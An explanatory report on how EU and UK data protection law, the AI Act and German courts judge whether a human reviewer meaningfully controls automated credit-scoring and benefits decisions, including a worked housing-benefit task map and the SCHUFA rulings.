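# How regulators and courts test whether a person really controls automated credit and benefits decisions

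## What the law asks about the person in the process

Banks, credit bureaus and benefits agencies use automated systems to score applicants, rank files and recommend outcomes. In many of these organisations, an employee then approves the result. Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom treats decisions made by a system alone more strictly than those in which a person takes a real part, so regulators and courts need to establish what the employee contributed. The main rules are Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018; Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of the GDPR; and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight.

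When a person approves a decision proposed by an automated system, the legal question is whether that person actually made the decision. The rights of the applicant or claimant depend on the answer. For example, a bank's system might score an online loan applicant below the bank's cut-off and propose a refusal, which a loan officer confirms after seeing only the score. A benefits agency's system might give a claimant's file a high risk score and propose stopping the payment, and a caseworker who has seen only that score signs the letter. In both cases, the letter carries an employee's name and the organisation can truthfully say that a person approved the outcome.

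### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing", including profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation or reliability. The article therefore applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and its effect is serious enough.

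The GDPR does not define "decision". In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice read the word broadly enough to cover a credit score that a lender draws on strongly.

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) is still the fullest account of which effects count. The EU's national data protection regulators wrote it jointly and revised it in February 2018. Its examples of a legal effect include entitlement to child or housing benefit, or the denial of it. A refused loan usually leaves the applicant's legal rights as they were, but the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a typical case of a similarly significant effect. The Working Party adds other decisions about eligibility for credit, and describes a card company that cuts a customer's limit because of how other people in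 the same area who shop at the same stores have behaved. The loan and the benefit in the example both meet this condition with little argument, so most of the dispute is over the word "solely".

The Working Party reads Article 22 as a general prohibition on the automated decisions it covers, although the article is worded as a "right". It points to the preamble, which says when such decisions "should be allowed" and so implies that otherwise they are not. On this reading, the article protects people whether or not they act, and an organisation cannot wait for somebody to object before it complies. This matters a good deal for credit and benefits, since many people who are refused never challenge the decision.

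The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may take a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. The contract exception is the natural one for lenders, but it is narrow. The Working Party says that automation is not "necessary" if other effective and less intrusive means would achieve the same goal. It says automation may qualify when, for example, an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot practically sift them by hand. A benefits agency has no contract with the claimant, and a claimant who depends on the payment cannot easily refuse consent, so in practice the agency needs a law that authorises the decision. If the decision uses special categories of data,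 such as health data, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest. This requirement will often apply to disability benefits.

An organisation that relies on an exception must at least give the person a way to obtain human intervention, to put their point of view and to contest the decision. It must also tell people that it makes automated decisions, explain the logic in terms they can follow, and describe the likely consequences. The Working Party gives the example of a lender that rejects an application because of a credit score. Even if a credit reference agency supplied the score, the lender must be able to explain it and the reasons behind it, and must give the applicant a contact through whom they can have the refusal reconsidered.

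### When a signature counts as involvement

The Working Party says that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", although a literal reading of "solely" would exempt any decision an employee touched. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The loan officer in the example comes close to fitting this description.

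Under the guidelines, a person's part counts only if the oversight is meaningful rather than a token gesture, the person has the authority and competence to change the decision, and they consider all the relevant data. An employee can meet one of these requirements and fail another. The caseworker may have full power to keep the payment going but fails because nobody opened the claimant's file. The loan officer might read the whole application with care, but that isn't enough if the bank's policy forbids approving anyone below the cut-off. In the guidelines' positive example, an automated process produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes account of *other factors* before making the final decision, which an employee who sees only the score cannot do.

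Human involvement is meaningful when a person takes part in a decision before it takes effect and can really change the outcome. A decision without such involvement is solely automated, even if a person signs the letter announcing it.

The guidelines are less helpful on what evidence would show that a reviewer assessed the cases. They set no minimum time for a review and no rate at which reviewers should disagree with the system. No single figure could show this, because a reviewer who agrees with a sound system a hundred times in a row may have assessed every case or none. Regulators have since written longer lists of criteria for judging this.

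Human review can fail through *rubber-stamping* or *automation bias*. Rubber-stamping is the routine approval of a system's outputs without assessing the case. It may have nothing to do with trust in the system, since a caseworker with a large enough daily quota will approve outputs that he or she privately doubts. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output too readily, even against other evidence. The Working Party's example of routinely applied profiles covers rubber-stamping fairly directly. Automation bias is harder for a legal test to address, because a conscientious reviewer can have authority, competence and all the data, and still give the score too much weight.

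### The British rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR's wording after leaving the EU and then changed it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles.

Article 22A puts into statute a test that the EU had left to guidance. A decision counts as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by means of profiling. The Act sets no threshold for profiling, but the clause makes the score's contribution to the outcome relevant, and a loan refusal based on a score alone is the extreme case.

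For the intelligence services, the same section of the Act treats a decision as entirely automated only where the process gives no human being an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence it. A loan officer with "confirm" and "reject" buttons has such an opportunity, even if he or she never thinks before clicking. Parliament used different wording for lenders and benefits agencies, which suggests that, for them, having the buttons is not enough.

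Articles 22B and 22C replace the EU's general prohibition with a general permission. An organisation may take most significant decisions by automated means alone, provided it has safeguards that give people information about the decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Two restrictions remain. First, an organisation may take a solely automated decision based even partly on special category data only with the person's explicit consent, or where there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Second, it may not rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes, as its legal ground for a solely automated decision. An ordinary refusal of credit based on repayment history therefore needs no human reviewer, while an automated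 decision on a disability benefit must meet the conditions of the first restriction.

Article 22D gives ministers a power that has no counterpart in Article 22 of the GDPR. The Secretary of State may make regulations, which Parliament must approve, declaring that cases of a given description do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to rule out review based on a score alone, or to declare minimal review sufficient.

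The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), revised its draft guidance to match. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, describes solely automated processes as those that "don't reflect real human control over the end result". It distinguishes making a decision from applying a rule that a person has already set. A shop terminal that rejects a type of payment card is only applying a rule, but a system that evaluates someone's past behaviour and refuses them on that basis is making a decision. One of its examples of a solely automated decision is a social security system that uses profiling to work out whether a person is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay. Under the draft, an organisation cannot rely on occasional spot checks, because the unchecked cases had no meaningful human involvement.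 The test therefore applies to each decision separately.

### Involvement before, review after

The law treats human involvement differently depending on whether it comes before or after a decision takes effect. Meaningful human involvement comes before, and determines whether the decision is solely automated. *Review on request* is the human review that a person may demand after a solely automated decision. The GDPR calls it human intervention. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local government technology office (LOTI) with the law firm Shoosmiths, makes the same distinction, since it treats human review as a factor in whether a decision is solely automated and also as a separate compliance task.

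Under the ICO's draft, human involvement in a decision counts as meaningful only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision, while someone can still change it. Later appeals therefore don't count, although a bank with a well-staffed appeals desk may want to say that people are involved in its lending decisions. In one of the draft's examples, a bank's system decides in real time, from a customer's spending and repayment history, whether to offer a higher credit limit. No employee looks at the case unless the customer challenges the result. The draft classes the decision as lacking meaningful human involvement, even though the customer can challenge it.

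The timing of human involvement matters because a claimant who wins a review six weeks after a payment stopped has still gone six weeks without it. Review on request also helps only those who ask, and asking takes time, some confidence and knowledge of the right. Human involvement before the decision covers everyone affected, provided the person involved has real control over the outcome.

The standards are similar for reviewers involved before a decision and those who review it afterwards on request. For review on request, the Working Party requires someone with the authority and capability to change the decision, who thoroughly assesses all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added. It sets no equivalent requirement to consider such additions before the decision, when the affected person may not yet know that anything is in question. In Britain, Article 22C requires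 only that the affected person can obtain "human intervention", and leaves the quality of that intervention to regulations and guidance.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the bank or agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

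Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring and benefits eligibility as high-risk uses, under access to essential services. It covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. It also covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. According to the Act's preamble, these uses are listed because a credit score can determine access to housing, electricity and telecommunications as well as money, and because people who apply for public assistance typically depend on it and are in a weak position relative to the authority.

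Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Act classifies a system as high-risk by its purpose, so a bank does not avoid that status by putting a nominal reviewer at the end of the process. The Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions, for instance because they perform only a preparatory task, but not any that profile people, as a credit score does. However, Article 14 of the Act mostly concerns what overseers are *able* to do. A bank could buy a system with an excellent override function, train its staff to use it, and still have loan officers who never do. The Act also applies only to AI systems, while Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind, including simple rules written by people.

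None of these oversight duties binds lenders or agencies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Euronews (2025) listed the assessment of loan applications among the uses that would get more time. Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and they took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The duties will now apply to the Annex III uses, which include access to essential services, from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Until then, the GDPR is the main basis for testing the person's role in an EU credit or benefits decision.

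### The unfinished revision of Article 22

The Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 in its package, but that part is not yet law. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, seemed to share some of this concern. Its first compromise draft appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted in March.

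A narrower change remained under consideration. The preamble to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, provides that a lender may use the contract exception to automate a decision even if a human could also have made it. This would weaken the argument, available under the Working Party's strict reading of "necessary", that a bank with capable loan officers does not need to automate its decisions.

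A joint committee draft in the Parliament largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). By the time the Austrian privacy group noyb published its analysis, *Ranking* (2026), members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy. The Council of the EU settled its position on 21 October, according to its announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026). The institutions will negotiate next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. For now, Article 22 still applies in its original form.

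### Why a nominal reviewer is worth having

All these rules give organisations a reason to put a person in the process, but Article 22 also gives them a reason to care little about what that person does. The Working Party describes how an organisation can legitimately add human involvement to avoid the restriction on full automation. An organisation that wants to make high-impact decisions from profiles, but cannot rely on consent, a contract or a law, may not fully automate them. It can, however, redesign the process by "significantly increasing the level of human intervention" until the decision is no longer solely automated.

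Reviewing applications properly is expensive because a loan officer needs the whole file, enough time to read it, training in what the score leaves out, and the authority to lend despite a poor score. An officer who just confirms scores needs only access to the system. Both officers sign the decision in the same way, so the applicant cannot tell which kind of review took place.

How much an organisation gains by presenting nominal human review as genuine depends on the jurisdiction. In the EU, it avoids Article 22's prohibition on solely automated decisions, along with the duties to offer review on request and to explain the system's logic. The Working Party treats that explanation as merely good practice when a decision falls outside Article 22. A British lender using ordinary financial data gains less, because it may automate openly and would save only the cost of the safeguards. A British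 agency that decides on health data gains more than the lender, because it still faces a real restriction. If the Council's wording on contracts survives, EU lenders will be in a position somewhat closer to the British lender's. Benefits agencies will not, because the contract exception was never open to them.

When a bank or agency passes off rubber-stamping as human involvement, the applicant or claimant gets no real assessment before the decision and no right under these articles to demand one afterwards. They would have been better off if the decision had been openly fully automated, because they could then have requested a review.

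Some duties apply regardless of what the human reviewer does. LOTI points out that many decisions outside Article 22 still carry obligations of human review and transparency under wider data protection law or the rules for public bodies. The GDPR also requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks made before processing begins, for extensive profiling that leads to significant decisions. The Article 29 Working Party interprets this duty as covering partly automated decisions too, because the relevant article refers to decisions "based on" automated processing and omits "solely". The Working Party asks organisations to record in the assessment how far people are involved in the decision and at what stage. If a bank writes that its loan officers assess every application, a regulator can compare that statement with what appears on the officers' screens.

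## Mapping which tasks the system does and which the person does

To check a bank's claim that its loan officers assess every application, a regulator has to know what was left for them to assess when they received it. By then a system may have collected the data, discarded some of it, turned the rest into a score and compared the score with a cut-off. Any test of the officer's role therefore starts with a map of the decision, which lists the steps in order and shows whether the system or a person carries out each one. This division of steps is called the *task allocation*.

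### Four stages of a decision

Engineers who study how people work with machines mapped this division of tasks long before data protection lawyers needed to. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. For a loan, the system retrieves the applicant's repayment history from a credit bureau, calculates a score, compares it with the bank's cut-off to reach a refusal, and sends the letter.

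Designers can automate each stage to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. At the selection stage, for instance, a system might list the options open to a caseworker, propose one and wait for approval, or act without asking. The idea of levels goes back to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Article 22 still requires a yes-or-no answer, so a lawyer who uses the model has to derive one from the levels of all four stages.

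The model is still useful to the lawyer, because the statement that a person approved the outcome describes only the selection stage. Suppose officers at two banks approve refusals. At the first bank, the officer receives the applicant's credit file and works out the risk. At the second, the officer receives a score. Both banks can say that a person approved the refusal, but a person does the analysis only at the first.

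Parasuraman and colleagues wrote for designers choosing what to automate. They judge a design mainly by how it affects the performance of the people who work with it, and then by factors such as the system's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. A regulator can use their four stages as a list of places to look, but no particular combination of levels of automation determines whether Article 22 applies.

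### What automation does to the task that remains

Organisations often justify how they divide tasks by pointing to what people and machines each do well. The best-known list of these strengths comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. According to the list, people are better at recalling relevant information from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment, while machines are better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and reasoning deductively. Engineers call such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

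It is still common to divide tasks by whether a machine or a person is better suited to them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection regulator, suggests that an algorithm is well suited to checking whether a job applicant has the required years of experience, while the quality of a cover letter generally needs a human reader. A benefits agency might similarly have its system compare incomes with the legal limit and have a caseworker assess cases of hardship.

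Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, objected that these lists treat automation as substitution, as if a machine could take over one part of the work and leave the rest unchanged. They argued that automation changes work qualitatively, transforming how people do it and forcing them to adapt their skills and routines. They proposed asking how to make people and machines "get along together" instead of asking who does what.

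An example in the Dutch draft illustrates the objection. A civil servant with a background in social work used to assess a family's finances by talking to them at home, and now both sides have to rely on an online form. The civil servant may have the same title and formal powers as before, but the task has changed from finding out about the family to reading the information that fits on the form.

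The tasks left to people can also be harder than the ones they lost. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, revisit the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that designers leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, often without adequate support. Designers also ask people to monitor a system that the organisation installed because it did the job more reliably or cheaply than people did. For example, a caseworker who no longer calculates entitlements by hand is still expected to notice when the calculation is wrong.

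Defenders of the lists point out that a designer must still decide whether to automate a given step, and that advice about cooperation does not settle that question. A regulator does not have to resolve the dispute, because the system already exists. But Dekker and Woods's objection affects what the map should contain, because a list of who performs each step would miss the change in the civil servant's work. The map also needs to record what each person sees and can change.

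The map should also describe the work as people actually do it. Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish "work-as-imagined", the assumptions people hold about how a job gets done, from "work-as-done". A flowchart in a bank's impact assessment shows work-as-imagined. The Dutch draft advises organisations to go through the process with a reviewer and look at what appears on the screen. This is much more reliable than asking the compliance department.

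### Where the person enters

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which calls meaningful human involvement "meaningful human intervention", describes three points at which a person may enter:

- **At the end.** The algorithm supplies the information needed for the decision, and a person then makes it.
- **Earlier in the process.** The algorithm deals with one aspect of the case, or offers a prediction or diagnosis, and a person investigates further before deciding.
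- **At several points.** A person might check the input data, assess what the algorithm makes of particular aspects, and assess the final output as well. Different employees often do these jobs, so the draft calls this a "team-in-the-loop" approach.

A caseworker who enters at the end of the process may receive the assembled facts and choose an outcome, or may receive an outcome and approve it. The draft describes merely checking an algorithm's output as less meaningful, especially when it is unclear how the algorithm reached it, because the decision "has essentially already been made". It contrasts an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" with one that supplies data points from which a teacher could draw a conclusion.

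Checking only the finished output is the weakest arrangement because an early error usually isn't visible there. If the system has the wrong income for a claimant, it will produce a refusal that follows correctly from the rules, and the caseworker would have to redo the earlier steps to find the mistake. Someone who checks the income before the system applies the rules can catch the mistake when it arises.

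The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, also points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the output a person sees often reflects analytical steps and decisions the system has already made. The paper recommends that organisations whose employees rely heavily on a system's recommendations presume that the process is automated and design their oversight accordingly. This is practical advice, as the paper doesn't interpret the law.

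Under the Dutch draft, a thorough human analysis at the end of the process can still be meaningful. Some respondents to the consultation wanted a stricter rule, under which an algorithm should not give the reviewer a final decision at all, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary of the responses, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). The final guidance of July 2025 still requires appropriate timing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

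The regulator's more permissive position is probably right. The stage at which a person gets involved matters mainly because it affects what they can see and change. A loan officer who comes in at the last step with the full credit file and permission to depart from the score has more control than one who confirms the applicant's identity at the start.

### People whom the reviewer never sees

Systems also sort cases onto different routes, some of which bypass the reviewer. *Is that your final decision?* (2021), by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, analyses this routing as part of what they call multi-stage profiling, where several automated and manual stages together determine what happens to a person.

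A lender's system might immediately reject the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants and pass the others to loan officers, who read every file carefully. The refusals in the bottom fifth are solely automated, even though the lender can truthfully say that people assess four-fifths of its applications and approve every loan it makes. Binns and Veale call attention to this kind of selective automation, which is easy to miss in an overall description of the process. The ICO's draft rule against relying on spot checks addresses a similar problem.

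An early step can also narrow the options for applicants who do reach a reviewer. A system might assign an applicant to a range of high-interest loans, and a loan officer then picks the most suitable one. The officer may have a genuine choice among those loans, but the applicant has already lost access to cheaper ones. In both examples, a regulator who examined only the last step would find a competent employee making real decisions.

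Binns and Veale found it hard to say which step in such a process is "the decision", since it could be the score, the sorting or the final letter. It is equally unclear how to judge whether a sorting step has a serious enough effect for Article 22, because the same step may do nothing to most claimants but cause a few to lose their payments. If *possible* effects count, the article protects everyone the system sorts, but if only *actual* effects count, the agency cannot know beforehand whose cases the article covers. Binns and Veale doubted that courts and regulators could find interpretations that were clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases.

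In its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the Court of Justice has since dealt with part of the question of when an outcome is a "decision". The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has left the general question open. Its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced the finished guidance, states that the guidance does not answer it.

One reason not to treat every automated sort as a decision is that an agency would then need one of the Article 22 exceptions to route claims to its local offices by postcode. The requirement of a serious effect excludes this kind of sorting. It would also exclude a queue that delays a claim by a day, but not a step that suspends somebody's rent support. *Risk selection*, the automated choice of which claimants or files get further checks, is harder to classify because its effect depends on what the checks involve and what happens to the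 payment in the meantime.

In *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024), a study of public decisions on migration, asylum and mobility, Francesca Palmiotto found that legal definitions of automated decisions fit poorly with systems that assist officials without replacing them. The article proposes a taxonomy of automated decision-making to complement the GDPR and the AI Act. The taxonomy is meant to help lawyers identify which fundamental rights a use of automation affects and which sector-specific laws apply, even where the decision as a whole is not "automated" in the legal sense.

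For benefits, this approach would treat the steps of a claim separately. Retrieving a claimant's bank records raises questions of privacy, while choosing which claimants to investigate raises questions of discrimination. Those questions remain even if a caseworker makes the final decision carefully. The taxonomy still does not remove the need to decide whether Article 22 applies, and Palmiotto leaves it to be refined through empirical work and by specialists in other areas of public law.

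### A housing-benefit claim, step by step

An invented claim shows how a map works. Its calculation loosely resembles one used in a real housing benefits system. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes that system, drawing on a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. The system decides on benefits with a decision tree that follows fixed rules, and uses a simple statistical model to calculate the benefit amount from income and cost limits.

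In the invented case, a warehouse worker applies to an agency that pays housing benefit to people with a yearly income of up to €21,000. The worker earns €1,500 a month and declares €18,000 a year. In March the employer also paid €600 in wages owed from an earlier year, so the payroll register shows €2,100 for that month. The agency's system multiplies the latest month's pay by twelve, arrives at €25,200 and proposes a refusal. The worker's actual income for the year will be €18,600, well within the limit.

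| Step | Stage | Who acts | What they see or use | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fill in the online form | Acquiring information | Claimant | Questions about income and rent, with no space for explanations | Their own answers, until they submit the form |
| 2. Retrieve the payroll record | Acquiring information | System | March pay of €2,100, with no note about the back pay | It adds the record to the file, and nobody checks it |
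| **3. Calculate yearly income: outcome in effect fixed** | Analysing information | System | March pay only | It sets the income at €25,200, which no employee can edit before the refusal takes effect |
| 4. Sort the claim | Selecting an action | System | The calculated income and the limit | It sends claims within the limit to an assessment team and proposes refusal for the rest |
| 5. Approve the refusal | Selecting an action | Caseworker | Name, calculated income, limit and proposed refusal | They can approve, or send the claim back for a recalculation from the same record |
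| 6. Send the letter and close the claim | Carrying out the action | System | The approved refusal | It puts the refusal into effect |
| 7. Review on request | After the decision | Another caseworker | The whole file and the claimant's payslips | They can correct the income and grant the benefit, but only after the refusal has taken effect |

A regulator can find the step that in effect fixed the outcome by working backwards from the refusal letter. At each step, the regulator asks whether anyone still had both the information and the power to change the result before the refusal took effect. The caseworker at step 5 had neither, since the screen did not show the back pay and a recalculation would have produced the same figure. The sorting at step 4 followed automatically from the income. At step 2 the outcome was still open, because a system that averaged several months' pay could have reached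 a figure below the limit. The calculation at step 3 therefore decided the claim.

The table shows that the assessment team receives only claims within the limit, so the people who most need a careful reading don't get one. This is Binns and Veale's selective automation, even though an employee approves the decision in every claimant's letter. The agency could make the process sound good without lying, by saying that a caseworker approves every refusal and that the team reads the complete file of every claim it receives.

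The table also helps to distinguish useful changes from cosmetic ones. A second caseworker at step 5, with the same screen and the same two buttons, would add a signature, but the outcome would still be fixed at step 3. In one example, the EDPS paper recommends that a welfare system alert a person, and hand over control when necessary, if income records conflict with the claimant's declared income. Here the two figures differ by €7,200. A better remedy would therefore be for the system to pass such claims to a caseworker before step 4, with the payslips and the power to correct the income. The outcome would then remain open until that caseworker had dealt with the claim. Giving the caseworker at step 5 the same documents and power would also work, but they would have to notice the discrepancy without an alert.

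### Two conditions for meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven try to define what such a remedy is meant to restore. They wrote against the background of the debate about autonomous weapons, and they set out two conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under the *tracing* condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who designed or operates the system, understands what it can do, and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

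A task map can reveal a failure of tracking. €600 of the March pay was a one-off, which is a good reason to grant the claim, but the table contains no step before the refusal where that fact could affect the decision. The map cannot establish that tracking succeeds. If the agency added the payslips to the caseworker's screen, the caseworker could consider the one-off payment but might still approve every refusal without reading it. Someone would have to test this, for instance by submitting two claims that differ only in the back pay and comparing the results. The person drawing the map also needs to know which reasons ought to count. For benefits, many of these are in the legislation, such as the rule that entitlement depends on yearly income.

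Tracing is harder to judge from a map because it depends on what people understand. The table identifies a caseworker who approved the refusal, but that caseworker does not know how the system calculated €25,200. Whoever chose to multiply one month's pay by twelve may understand the method but work for a software supplier and never hear about the claimants it affects. A regulator can use the map to find these people, but must then question them or look at their training.

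Respondents to the Dutch consultation worried about the same gap. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary, they said organisations may shift responsibility to individual reviewers although errors often result from wider choices. They added that the reviewers' presence can then make a system seem legitimate while it becomes harder to hold to account. Respondents also asked whether organisations can impose requirements on outside developers or must accept design choices that limit what a reviewer can do.

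The two conditions differ from the legal test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the responsible person to be a designer. A fully automatic benefits system could therefore in principle meet both conditions if it responded to the right reasons and its designers understood its effects. Its decisions would still be solely automated under Article 22, because designers take no part in individual claims.

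## When a credit score is already the decision

In the housing-benefit example, one agency ran both the system that fixed the outcome and the office that signed the letter. Consumer lending often splits these roles between two companies. A credit bureau calculates a score and a bank buys it, so when a rejected applicant asks who made the decision, each can name the other. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as SCHUFA, after the credit bureau involved.

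### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells its business customers how creditworthy consumers are. To estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan, for example, it places them in a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as that group has. SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman, whom the court calls OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. OQ then asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong.

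SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods. It cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which elements it had used and how it had weighted them. It also said that it only sent information to its contractual partners, and that they made the decisions. On this view, Article 22 could apply only to the lender, if at all.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner declined to act in June 2020, and she appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court doubted SCHUFA's defence because, in practice, the score normally determined whether and how a lender would contract with someone. It asked the CJEU whether calculating a score already counts as a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

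### How the court closed the gap

The CJEU found that a "decision" under Article 22(1) is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. It spent little time on whether the decision was solely automated, since nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the Wiesbaden court had already described it as automated in its question. On the seriousness of the effect, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that banks refuse consumers with an insufficient score a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit.

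The court then considered the consequences of accepting SCHUFA's defence that the score was only preparation for the bank's decision. OQ would be unable to demand an explanation of the scoring from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. She could ask the bank, but banks generally don't have that information. Article 22's restrictions and safeguards would also not apply to the scoring, despite its significant effect on her. The CJEU called this "a lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would circumvent the article.

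In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit bureau makes an automated individual decision when it calculates a person's score automatically and a third party draws strongly on that score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with them. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR applies.

The gap argument explains why the bureau must answer for the score, but not why that duty should begin only when the bank relies strongly on the score. An applicant whose bank gives the score moderate weight has just as much trouble finding out how the bureau calculated it. The threshold comes from Article 22's requirement of a serious effect, and it leaves the gap open for these applicants.

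The CJEU placed the decision at SCHUFA, where the calculation was automated, so it did not examine the work of anyone at the bank or need to rule on whether a loan officer's confirmation mattered. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, a study of German lending, read the holding more broadly, as meaning that a process remains solely automated when a person is added who draws strongly on the system's output. That would be a sensible rule, and it fits the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, but the holding does not establish it. If a bank calculates its own score, there is no third party, and a regulator has to apply the ordinary test of meaningful human involvement.

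### What "draws strongly" leaves undefined

The CJEU set no figure for strong reliance. The phrase "almost all cases" describes what the Wiesbaden court found about banks, and the CJEU did not say whether 80 or 60 per cent would also be enough. The judgment's wording also varies. A score that plays a "determining role" seems to carry more weight than one on which a bank draws strongly. The language of the case was German, and German courts use the word *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively" than to "strongly".

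A high refusal rate may not show that a bank relies on the score. Suppose that two banks each refuse 19 out of 20 applicants with low scores. At the first, officers see the score and reject the application. At the second, officers assess the applicant's income and debts before they see the score, and usually reach the same result because people with low scores often have strained finances. Only the first bank draws strongly on the score, although both have the same refusal rate. Telling them apart requires evidence of how the officers worked, which review records only partly provide.

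It is also unclear whether the test concerns a bank's general practice or one person's application. The CJEU relied on a general pattern to establish a serious effect, but Article 22 protects individuals. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score might still have refused a particular applicant because of a forged payslip. The pattern also concerned only insufficient scores. A good score may only get an applicant through to the next check. If so, the same scoring method would produce a decision about applicants with low scores but only background information about those with good ones.

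The test also creates a problem for the bureau, because whether it has made a decision depends on how another company later uses the score. SCHUFA could ask its customers to promise not to rely too heavily on its scores. But a bank's management would base that promise on how it imagines the work is done, and a loan officer with many applications to clear in a day may still rely heavily on the score.

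### Who has to prove that the bank relied on the score

A rejected applicant rarely knows how the bank reached its decision, so it matters a great deal who has to prove that the bank relied on the score. German courts at first disagreed. In April 2025, LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, presumed that a company that pays for a score relies on it unless evidence shows otherwise. Three months later, OLG München (2025), the higher regional court in Munich, required claimants to show specifically that a decision in their own case rested wholly or at least decisively on the score. It reasoned that Article 22 doesn't protect people from the mere creation of a score. In an appeal from Memmingen, published on the Bavarian legal database Gesetze Bayern (2025), the judges concluded that courts must examine reliance case by case, so a consumer cannot get a general injunction against scoring.

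The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, took a position between these on 21 October 2026. Four people had asked SCHUFA how it calculated their scores. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), SCHUFA had already sent them tables of their scores, rating levels and estimated probabilities of payment, along with the types of data it had used. The higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose more. The Federal Court overturned those rulings and sent the cases back (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026).

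According to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), the court held that a credit bureau must explain a score only if the score was decisive for something with serious consequences, such as a company's refusal of a contract. The consumer must in principle prove this, but the court presumes that the score was decisive if the consumer shows that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an adverse decision about the contract soon afterwards.

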